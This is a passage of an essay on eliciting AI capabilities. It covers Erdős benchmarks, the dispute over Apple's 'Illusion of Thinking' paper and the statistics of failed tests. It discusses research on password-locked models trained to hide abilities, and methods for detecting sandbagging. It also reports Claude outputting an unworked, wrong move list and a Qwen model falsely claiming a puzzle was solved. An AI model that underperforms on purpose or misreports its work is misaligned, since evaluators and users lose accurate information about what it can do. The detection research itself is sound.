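More money alone doesn't explain the rise from two to five. Astra had already spent more than $363 on problem 548 in the benchmark run without solving it, so the later success must have come from luck or the changed software. Solving problem 571 did cost more than Astra had available in the benchmark run, but two of the three attempts failed, so chance probably mattered there too.

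The extra solutions were also expensive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The additional attempts raised the score from 3% to 7%. Astra never solved 63 of the conjectures, although Epoch tried 56 of them two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts.

The requirement to use Lean may hide some of Astra's ability. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a proof and run out of money while translating it into Lean.

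Others have since solved more of the conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The list shows that some conjectures Astra failed on were solvable. But it includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so we can't use it to estimate how many more Astra could have solved with better elicitation.

### Cases of little or no gain

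More elaborate software sometimes makes no difference to results. Before Epoch's researchers built the Erdős benchmark, evaluators had tested two additions on OEIS Open, a set of 492 conjectures about number sequences that also requires Lean proofs. One was a richer agent with persistent memory, a to-do list and the ability to delegate work to copies of itself. The other was an offline library of mathematics papers. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, neither made a difference to accuracy compared with a basic ReAct agent with minimal tools. They included both in the Erdős benchmark anyway, in case future models could make better use of them.

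Allowing longer answers may also do little to improve scores. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) tested two DeepSeek models on 150 mathematics questions, first with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer and then with 8,192. Accuracy rose by 1.33 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.67 to 4.33, so the true effect could be zero.

Preventing cut-offs could add at most 1.7 points, because only 5 of the 300 answers at the lower limit had stopped before reaching a result. With the higher limit, three of those five were correct and two were wrong. Three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, hit the lower limit much more often on the same questions, in 49 of 450 answers. Yang and Hou didn't test those models with the higher limit, but preventing cut-offs could have added up to 11 points. An evaluator can count the unfinished answers before paying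 for a larger budget.

A larger difference in the same study came from the scoring. An automatic scorer put the DeepSeek models 7.89 points behind the Qwen models. After three other language models re-examined some of the rejected answers, DeepSeek was 6.89 points ahead. The check was lopsided, covering 93% of DeepSeek's rejected answers and only 31% of Qwen's. Even so, the comparison moved by almost 15 points though the models' answers hadn't changed. When two teams with different graders report different scores for a model, as in the olympiad, some of the gap may come from the grading rather than from elicitation.

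A model may also gain nothing from better elicitation because it already scores near the test's maximum, as Gemini 3 Flash did on the PlanBench planning tests. Most of the Erdős conjectures, by contrast, seem to have been too hard for anything Epoch tried.

### Wording, computation and tools

A prompt that raises a model's score may work mainly by getting the model to do more computation. In the best-known case, from 2022, Suzgun and colleagues assembled BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than the average human rater. When they added examples with written-out reasoning to the prompt, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17.

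In one of the tasks, Web of Lies, several people each say whether another is lying, and the model has to say whether the last one tells the truth. With ordinary examples in the prompt, PaLM scored about 50% at every size, no better than guessing. With step-by-step examples, the smallest version still scored about 45%, but the largest reached nearly 100%. Anyone who had tested PaLM only with ordinary examples would have concluded that making it bigger didn't help.

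Writing out their reasoning also gave the small versions of PaLM extra computation, but their results did not improve, so the extra computation helped only models that could use it. By 2025, the best models were close to perfect on many of the tasks, and researchers at Google DeepMind published a harder replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

Rewording a prompt can make a large difference when the original doesn't make clear what the model should produce, even if the change adds little or no computation. Adding "with yes or no" to Korde and Resnik's prompts, for example, greatly improved Command R+'s results. Rewording usually helps less once the task is clear. The olympiad hints changed how much Gemini had to search, but it found both solutions without them.

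The olympiad pipeline is mostly a way to use more computation. The same model does every job in it, so its improvements didn't come from a better model checking the work. Its prompts still matter, because a model given the same number of tokens but not told to look for errors might have wasted them. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the computation, someone would have to let Gemini use as much computation as the pipeline did in a simpler way, such as a much larger tournament, and have the same judges mark both sets of proofs.

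The effect of tools varies the most. Models needed Python for the letter-string puzzles, but the library of papers in OEIS Open made no difference, perhaps because none of the papers contained the missing step.

Adding other models is a different kind of help. Scientific American describes a system that can consult a "council" including Claude and Gemini when it gets stuck. It did best in a test of ten mathematics problems, solving six or seven, but some of its wrong answers cost almost $1,000. Because the score reflects the group's combined work, it doesn't measure what better elicitation could get from any one model.

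### Whether newer models need less help

Newer models seem to depend less on the prompter's skill. Reasoning models don't need the step-by-step examples that PaLM did, so skilled prompters no longer gain an advantage by supplying them. GPT-5 did slightly worse with an elaborate prompt than with a plain one.

In 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a research problem that the mathematician Will Brian and a colleague had posed in 2019 and failed to solve. A reader of Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* objected that the pair had found just the right series of prompts, and called it "Clever Hans territory". But Epoch also got solutions from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in its scaffold for testing models on such problems. Although these models succeeded only some of the time, it's unlikely that all three owed their solutions to Barreto and Price's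 steering.

OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten open problems. One result, that nonsofic groups exist, settled a long-standing question in algebra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have since proved this too, in their ordinary chat interfaces and without a harness. He thinks the barrier is often just asking the right question. Asking the right question is a kind of elicitation, but people knew which question to ask only because Astra had already answered it. We also can't infer from a few such successes how often Sol and Fable fail on similar problems.

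The effect of prompt wording on scores may be shrinking, but newer models still gain a great deal from memory and computation. A harness that preserved Astra's reasoning between moves added 36 points to its ARC-AGI-3 score at maximum effort, and Astra found more solutions to the Erdős conjectures when it had a larger budget and more attempts.

In the olympiad results, the pipeline added 71 points for Grok 4, which had the lowest starting score, and 45 for GPT-5, which had the highest. GPT-5 had less room to improve, since all three models ended up solving the same five problems, so its smaller gain doesn't show that the gap is narrowing. To find out, researchers would have to run several generations of models with the same plain prompt and the same strong pipeline, on tasks hard enough that none of the models gets close to full marks.

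## The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested the reasoning models of the day on four puzzles that can be made harder by adding pieces. They reported that accuracy collapsed once a puzzle passed a certain size, and suggested that current methods may have run into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics replied within days that the test was faulty. Other researchers then repeated parts of the experiment, and the Apple team revised its paper.

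### Four puzzles and a collapse

In Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the bottom disk, the player must move all the others out of the way, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks.

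In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. The fourth puzzle was Blocks World, which Kambhampati's group had also used.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its non-reasoning model V3, and a few other reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. They allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer and collected 25 answers for each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure.

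On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did about as well as their reasoning counterparts, or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model failed on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point they also started to use fewer tokens to reason, although they mostly had plenty of their budget left.

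In a further experiment, Shojaee and colleagues added a complete algorithm for Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The Apple team took this as a sign that the models have trouble following logical steps, not just finding a solution.

### How small mistakes add up

A model that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long puzzles. If it gets each move right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of making m moves without a mistake is pᵐ. The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move has about a 36% chance of solving it without a mistake. At 99.99%, the chance is about 90%.

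| Disks | Moves | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% | Flawless at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 4% |

This explains how a score can fall steeply without any sudden change in the model. R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. With the same accuracy, it would solve about 3% of 9-disk puzzles, and there would be a 43% chance of failing all 25 attempts. So R1's collapse at 9 disks could have happened without a breakdown in its reasoning at that size.

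The position of the mistakes is harder to explain. At 99.9% accuracy, the first mistake would come after about 1,000 moves on average. Claude's first mistake usually came around move 100 with 10 disks, and around move 40 or 50 with 8 disks, so its accuracy was closer to 98% or 99%. With 12 disks it sometimes failed before move 50, although it had got past move 100 with 10. If its error rate had stayed the same, extra disks wouldn't have made the first mistake come earlier.

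Compounding errors don't explain the failures on River Crossing. The puzzle with three pairs takes 11 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve it about 99% of the time. Claude typically broke a rule by move 4. River Crossing requires the model to search for a sequence of moves that works, whereas a simple rule gives every next move in Tower of Hanoi.

### A joke with some good objections

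The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had Anthropic's model Claude Opus do most of the writing. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025), the first version listed "C. Opus" as an author.

Lawsen's strongest objection concerned River Crossing. The Apple team used a boat with three seats for every puzzle with more than three pairs, but puzzles with six or more pairs can't be solved with that boat. The models got zero on those puzzles whatever they answered. Lawsen also wrote that they got zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but he gave no transcripts in which a model did so.

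He also objected that long solutions don't fit in an answer. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes 40,950 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 81,910, which is over the limit of 64,000. Failures at 13 or more disks therefore can't be used to judge reasoning. But the models were already failing at 8 disks, where a solution takes only 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit.

In his first version, Lawsen calculated that models would reach the limit at 6 or 7 disks. He had assumed that a model writes out its whole list of moves again at every step of its thinking. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and he corrected the calculation. He then argued that models stop early by choice, and quoted one that had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A program that only checks moves can't tell whether a model chose to stop or lost track of the solution.

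Some models do lose track of the puzzle. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of Qwen3-4B, a small model running without a reasoning mode, on a 7-disk puzzle. The model moved correctly until move 23, when it tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3, a mistake too early for an output limit to explain. It kept making illegal moves up to move 63, about halfway through the 127 it needed, and then stated that all the disks had reached the target peg.

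In his own experiment, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. He reported "very high accuracy" but gave no figures, and said that he couldn't afford enough trials for a strong statistical test. The program is also a standard exercise that the models had probably seen many times in training. Still, his result fits well with Apple's finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help. Both suggest that the models already knew how to solve the puzzle but had trouble carrying out the solution step by step.

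Another objection was that the Blocks World prompt asked for the "minimum" sequence of moves, which is much harder to find than a sequence that merely works. The scoring program accepted any valid solution, but the prompt didn't say so. Apple's revised paper omits the word "minimum" from the prompt.

News sites took Lawsen's text seriously. 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) called it a detailed rebuttal. The Decoder reported that Lawsen then called it a joke full of errors and said that watching it go viral was "kind of scary". Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes a post, apparently by Lawsen, that describes the text as "obvious satire". Kellogg added that the text still described real problems with the Apple paper, such as the impossible puzzle.

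Gary Marcus's *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* mocked the people who were still sharing Lawsen's joke and argued that Apple's result stood because models had failed with only 8 disks. Marcus was right that the token limits Lawsen cited couldn't explain this failure. But Lawsen was also right that six pairs can't cross in a boat with three seats.

### What Chan saw in the transcripts

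Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, reran the Tower of Hanoi test and read the answers. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025) reports that with 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then produce a wrong list of moves without working them out. This would explain why the models thought less about larger puzzles. Chan considered this behaviour good judgement, since the model had noticed that working through the moves by hand would be long and error-prone.

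It also shows that even a careful scorer can find it hard to tell stopping from failing. Apple's team filtered out answers in the wrong format, but Claude's list was in the right one, so the program would have recorded an ordinary mistake, often an early one. This may be why Claude failed sooner with 12 disks than with 10. Chan's explanation doesn't cover the failures at 7 and 8 disks, though, because he saw this behaviour only with 9 or more.

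Chan's River Crossing results support the sceptics. Models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when it appeared under one of its common names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", than when it was about actors and agents. They sometimes gave the right answer even though their reasoning hadn't reached it, so they were probably remembering it. If the models' ability depends on the puzzle's name, it is mostly an ability to recall a solution, though a prompter could say that Apple's unusual wording had hidden it.

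He accepted that no model of the time could write out the 32,767 moves for 15 disks in Apple's format. He doubted that he could write out even 1,023 moves without a mistake, and said he would write a program instead. So he thought Apple might have found a limit on carrying out long procedures by hand, which is much narrower than a limit on reasoning. Marcus disagreed, because he thinks an artificial general intelligence should be able to carry out such procedures reliably.

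### Shorter steps and a Python interpreter

To test whether long answers were the problem, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position the model had reached. Gemini attempted puzzles with 3 to 10 disks, ten times each, and still failed consistently at about 8 disks and above.

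They also let two copies of the model take turns, but the pair did worse and began to struggle at 4 disks. In most trials, the copies made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

These results make it hard to blame every failure on output length, but they don't show how much the shorter steps helped. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compared Gemini's scores with scores for Claude and R1 that they had estimated from Apple's graphs. To measure the effect of the steps, they would have needed Gemini's score when it wrote the whole solution in one answer. The new set-up may also have made the task harder in one way, since the model had to work out what to do next from a half-finished position.

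If the puzzle is split so that a model chooses one move at a time, researchers can ask for each move several times and take the majority answer, which neither set-up did. Suppose again that the model's accuracy is 99.9% per move and its mistakes are independent. With three votes, a move is wrong only if at least two votes are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. The chance of a flawless run with 10 disks rises from 36% to 99.7%. With five votes, even a run with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, would be flawless 99% of the time.

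Voting only corrects random slips. If the model misunderstands a position, most of its votes there will be wrong. The software would also have to keep track of the disks, so any success would be partly due to the software. But it would show that a model that fails the long puzzle can make each move reliably.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested River Crossing using only solvable puzzles and almost the same prompts as Apple. Gemini did well with a two-person boat, which makes the puzzle solvable for at most three pairs, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain why the models Apple tested failed on small puzzles. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved the puzzle for as many as 100 pairs.

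The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model doesn't have to search for a solution. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Each actor stays with their own agent, so nobody breaks the rule, and repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips. The model does have to keep up this simple pattern for a long time, which is more than the models Apple tested managed in Tower of Hanoi.

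The same point weakens *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025), by three researchers at the drug company Pfizer. It argues that the models lacked tools, not reasoning, and calls this an "agentic gap". Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and a boat for three. With a Python interpreter, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. The larger boat makes the puzzle easier, but the comment presents this result as far beyond the point where models had collapsed.

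Their fairer comparison is the five-pair puzzle, which o4-mini solved once it could run a search in Python. GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning mode, also solved it with Python. On the 20-pair puzzle, both models started with a bad plan. GPT-4o carried its plan out without noticing that it broke the rules, while o4-mini tested its plan in Python, saw it fail and found a better one. These are case studies without success rates, but they suggest that a tool helps more when the model uses it to check its own work.

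Khan and colleagues also found that o4-mini, without tools, sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". This weakens Lawsen's claim that models had recognised the unsolvable puzzles. A model that says "impossible" whenever it gets stuck will be right about the unsolvable case of six pairs and a boat for three without understanding why.

### Apple's reply

Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in an appendix to the revised paper. They removed all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and all River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They said River Crossing puzzles of that size need a boat for four, which makes them less suitable for testing planning, but didn't say outright that the original puzzles had no solution. They mainly argued that the models had already failed at sizes nobody disputed, such as 8 disks and three pairs, and often early in the solution.

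To test whether random sampling had caused the collapse, they ran R1 at temperature 0. It failed at 8 disks, where it had solved 18.2% of attempts with ordinary sampling. This shows that random draws weren't the only source of mistakes. But repeated runs at temperature 0 add little information, so the test amounts to about one attempt per puzzle. R1 had an 82% chance of failing any one attempt with ordinary sampling, so the result doesn't rule out that small mistakes add up.

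Chan had suggested that supplying the algorithm didn't help because the models already knew it. In response, the Apple team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less famous, and again saw no improvement. But unlike the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, which determines every move, the one they supplied for Checker Jumping consists of trying every legal move and going back when stuck. The model still has to do the whole search, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether it can carry out steps that someone else has worked out.

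They also defended the decision to withhold tools. They wrote that a teacher who sets an integration problem already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method, so software would defeat the purpose. This is a fair reason to test a model without Python, but it doesn't answer Chan's complaint that people will mostly use these models with such tools, and that a model that writes the right program has shown some understanding of the puzzle.

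### What an agreement beforehand would have prevented

The impossible puzzles would have been the easiest fault to avoid. Six pairs and a boat can be split between two banks in at most 8,192 (2¹³) ways, and a short program can search them all almost instantly. A critic who saw the list of puzzles in advance would have had good reason to run one. They could also have multiplied the number of moves by 10 tokens per move and ruled out Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks as too long.

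The two sides could also have agreed to record three outcomes separately: the model works through the moves and makes a mistake, it declines, or it guesses a list of moves after deciding not to work them out. Chan found the third by reading transcripts after the paper was out. If the Apple team had looked for it during a pilot run, they could have tried a prompt telling Claude to work through every move, and learned whether it was unwilling or unable to do so.

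Written predictions made beforehand would have changed how the algorithm experiment could be interpreted. Apple's team expected the algorithm to help a great deal and found the result surprising. Chan's explanation implies that the algorithm shouldn't help, but he gave it only after seeing the result. If both had recorded their predictions first, they might have chosen a better test, such as an invented puzzle in which an unfamiliar rule determines every move.

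The critics also needed rules, which would have required Lawsen to say how many programs he asked for and how many worked, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues to run Gemini on the whole puzzle in one answer.

Marcus thinks writing out moves by hand is a good test of reasoning, while Chan thinks a person or a model should write a program. Agreeing on methods would not have settled that disagreement. But both could have accepted a claim narrower than one about reasoning in general. The Apple team could have claimed only that the reasoning models they tested, given 64,000 tokens and no tools, rarely wrote out the 255 moves for 8 disks without a mistake.

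## How much failed effort supports a claim of a limit

The narrow claim about 8 disks only describes what happened in Apple's test. The claim that the models lack the ability goes further, because it implies that better elicitation would have failed too. Critics usually reply that the researchers didn't try hard enough, and a short calculation shows how much the amount of effort matters.

### How far a failure should change your mind

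Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model can do the task. Let s be the chance that the evaluators' effort would reveal the ability if the model has it. After the effort fails, the probability that the model can do the task is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

The term p(1 − s) is the chance that the model has the ability and the evaluators miss it. The term 1 − p is the chance that the model doesn't have it. (The formula assumes that a model without the ability never passes by luck.)

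Suppose there is an even chance that a model can handle the 400-boat ferry timetable. An evaluator tries one hurried prompt, which would reveal the ability 30% of the time if the model had it. When the prompt fails, the probability that the model has the ability falls only from 50% to 41%. If the effort had been good enough to reveal the ability 95% of the time, the probability would have fallen to 5%.

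| Probability before the test | After failure, s = 30% | After failure, s = 95% | After failure, s = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 5% | 1% |
| 90% | 86% | 31% | 8% |

Let s be the chance that an effort would reveal an ability if the model had it. Someone who has seen many supposed limits disappear might start out 90% confident that the model has the ability, and would still be at 31% after an effort with an s of 95% failed. A sceptic who started at 10% would be below 1%. They can disagree this much about the model and still agree about the test, because a failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1 − s, whatever the starting estimate. Prompters and sceptics would therefore do better to argue about s. A developer that starts from even odds and wants to bring the estimated chance of a dangerous ability down to 1% needs an s of about 99%.

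More attempts raise the chance of finding an ability the model has only if they could fail for different reasons. If two independent approaches would each find the ability half the time, at least one of them will find it 75% of the time. But if ten rewordings of a prompt all demand a one-word answer and the first fails, the other nine probably will too, so they add very little.

### What twenty failures rule out

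An evaluator who runs one prompt 20 times without a success can say, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate with that prompt is below about 14%. A model with a 14% success rate would fail all 20 runs only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). If all n independent runs fail, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives 95% after one failure, 45% after five and 1% after about 300.

For most of the Erdős conjectures that Astra never solved, Epoch made two to five attempts. Even if every attempt used the same settings, five failures on a conjecture would be compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

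A low success rate can still matter. A model that succeeds in 3% of runs is more likely than not to fail all 20 runs in a test. But a user who can recognise a success and make 100 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

The bound doesn't apply to other prompts. A thousand more runs of Command R+ on the three badly worded implicature templates would have shown very precisely that it scored near 1% on them, but four extra words would still have raised its score to about 80%.

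### Looking for abilities that are known to be there

Evaluators can't measure s on the model in question, because they don't know whether it has the ability. They can instead use a positive control, which means trying the same method on a model known to have the ability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without using the password. The tasks were programming, mathematics, criticising faulty code and answering multiple-choice questions.

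Of the prompts tested, only those containing something very close to the password worked. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help, and neither did simple jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's training.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, was much more effective. On tasks with long answers, one good worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. A model is very unlikely to have learned to program from one example, so the training must have released an ability it already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also recovered the ability in the others.

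The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, it performed better than Llama but often far below its own hidden ability. They point out that this result weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This often worked if the locked model sometimes got a problem right. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because there were few correct answers to strengthen. It did not work if the locked model produced random text.

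*The Elicitation Game* (2025) repeated the idea with a second kind of model that is harder to unlock. When the password is absent, its training changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model. Steering, or altering a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. In programming, only fine-tuning recovered the new kind's ability. For that model and task, s for prompting alone therefore looks close to zero, though it was much higher for multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who wants to know s for programming needs a control that involves programming.

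*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) later found that writing the first words of a model's answer for it partly recovers a hidden ability, with no training or examples. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also had success with training, but warned that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues had given a possible explanation: they had specially trained their models to do the hidden task well. An ability that nobody trained for may be harder to bring out.

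These controls may therefore overestimate how well fine-tuning works. They may underestimate prompting, because an ordinary model's abilities aren't locked behind a secret word, so a sensible prompt has a better chance of drawing them out. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor test of prompting methods.

Supporting a high s also takes many controls. If a method finds the hidden ability in all 20 control cases, the bound from the last section applies in reverse, and s is above about 86% with 95% confidence. If s is 86%, a failure on the real model lowers an even chance that it has the ability to 12%. The method would need 59 controls without a miss to show that s is above 95%, and about 300 to show that it is above 99%.

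Anyone proposing a new elicitation procedure could try it on old models whose abilities others discovered late, if those models are still available. PaLM and the Web of Lies puzzles are one such case.

### Scores that stop rising, and failures with a known cause

A score that stops rising with extra effort can make a negative result look stronger than it is, as the password-locked models show. When the examples were Llama's solutions, adding more never brought the score up to the hidden level. On code criticism, even good examples left the score well below that level. An evaluator without the password would have taken both plateaus for the model's limit.

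A plateau is better evidence of a limit when several different methods stall at the same level. In code criticism, reinforcement learning got most of the way to the hidden level when the locked model's starting answers were good enough, so trying a second method would have shown that the limit was false.

Knowing the cause of a failure also helps, though it often supports a narrower claim than the original one. For example, if a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because it reads tokens rather than letters, it should do better when someone types the letters separately, and the failure is weak evidence that it can't count.

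*Deflating Deflationism* makes a similar point about people. After reading a list with words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many people are sure that the list also contained "sleep". Psychologists attribute this error to related words activating one another in memory, and nobody concludes that people can't remember words. The explanation predicts which lists will fool people. A sceptic with an equally specific explanation of a model's failure could predict failures on new tasks. If those failures occurred, they would be much harder to blame on one bad prompt.

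### A proof about prompts

A proof can cover prompts that nobody has tried. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) prove that some sets of tasks cannot be done perfectly through prompting alone, however large the model or its training data.

Their argument treats a prompt as a message with limited room. The user has one of K equally likely tasks in mind, and the model has to work out which. Let B be the most information about the task that can reach the part of the model that solves it, and let δ be the least average loss from giving the same response to two different tasks. If tasks from this set make up a share α of everything users ask for, then the average loss is at least

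αδ × [1 − (B + log 2) / log K]

whenever the bracket is positive, which requires B to be less than log K − log 2.

For example, picking one of 1,024 tasks takes 10 bits of information. If 4 bits get through, the bracket is 1 − (4 + 1)/10, so the loss is at least half of αδ. If 9 bits get through, the guaranteed minimum loss is zero, so the theorem no longer rules out perfect performance.

The paper's example is a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale, although its severity can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Every severity within a band 0.1 wide produces the same report, so the model's best guess is the middle of the band, and its typical error will be about 0.03. More data about other patients won't reduce this error. But the patient could write "between 7 and 8, and worse than yesterday", so the limit in this example comes from the scale, not from language.

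A second theorem covers models that understand the task but may not give the best answer. For example, if safety rules forbid a model from putting the probability of an emergency above 50%, it will be wrong about a patient whose true probability is 90%.

The theorems help explain ambiguous prompts. If half the passengers who ask "When is the next boat?" want a clock time and half want the number of minutes until it leaves, neither a model nor a person given only those words can satisfy them all with one short answer.

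These theorems give much less support to the usual failure claims. They prove that hard sets of tasks exist, but not that planning, diagnosis or any particular benchmark is one of them. To apply the first theorem to a failed test, someone would have to estimate B and show that it was too small. That would be difficult for a benchmark that states each problem in full. Even if B were too small, a follow-up question or an image could raise it, and Mguni and colleagues suggest richer inputs and interaction as remedies. The theorem that a transformer can't solve many multi-step problems in a single pass is more useful to a sceptic, because it identifies the problems and the condition under which the model can't solve them.

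### Two rejected research papers

For most abilities there is no proof of a limit, so evaluators have to weigh attempts, transcripts and comparisons. For example, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, extra computing for experiments and full access to the internet. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work.

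They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Of the eleven collaborators who had answered a question about the engineering beforehand, nine expected the agents to fail at it. The agents did all of it, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed servers, but they gave up their best ideas after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

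Kirgis and colleagues tried hard to get a better result. They did two trial runs, increased the amount of reasoning, added instructions against the faults they had seen and asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold, with little success. They also gave the agents an extra day. To check whether the scaffold was to blame, they repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent found better data, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

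The number of failures alone is weak evidence. Even if the three main runs had been identical, three failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. The transcripts make the evidence considerably stronger, because the agents were far from success and went wrong in similar ways.

It's harder to say what s was. A bug in the scaffold made the first two agents lose part of their working memory, 5 times in one run and 14 in the other. The team spent less time preparing the Codex harness, and couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had restricted its AI research abilities. Two thirds of the collaborators surveyed beforehand said the scaffold's limits might explain a failed run. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without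 human help.

The team did have a positive control of sorts for engineering, since a similar set-up with an earlier Claude model had built and released an iPhone app. It had none for research, but a later system suggests one. Google's *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports success on 86 of 107 research problems taken from conference papers. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, the system uses Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments, and nine human reviewers rated 33 of its papers as about equal to accepted ones. If Kirgis and colleagues' scaffold failed on the problems that ScientistTwo solved, the scaffold would be a likely cause.

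The two results are compatible, though. ScientistTwo's problems came with data and a program to score each attempt, whereas the agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what counted as progress. The evidence for ScientistTwo also comes mostly from its builders. They report that 72.1% of its papers met the acceptance standard of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool. Kirgis and colleagues' agents used the same tool, and it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected.

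Another team had similar trouble with AI reviewers. *MLReplicate* (2026) sent 37 papers by several autonomous research systems to an automated review process, which accepted 10. Human reviewers then judged those 10 much more harshly. This second negative result, from different researchers and systems, makes it less likely that one team's prompts fully explain the failures.

Gusev and Bernal Neira draw a stricter conclusion from the pair of Opus 4.8 studies, arguing that a measured limit applies only to one model, on one date, with one system built around it. To show how quickly such limits can become outdated, they cite a test made from real scientific work, on which Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22% and GPT-6 Astra 65% (Astra's developer reported that model's score). They have a stake in this argument, since their paper presents a large body of research by AI agents, most of which they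 haven't yet checked. Their rule is still sensible, as what happened to Hofstadter's examples showed.

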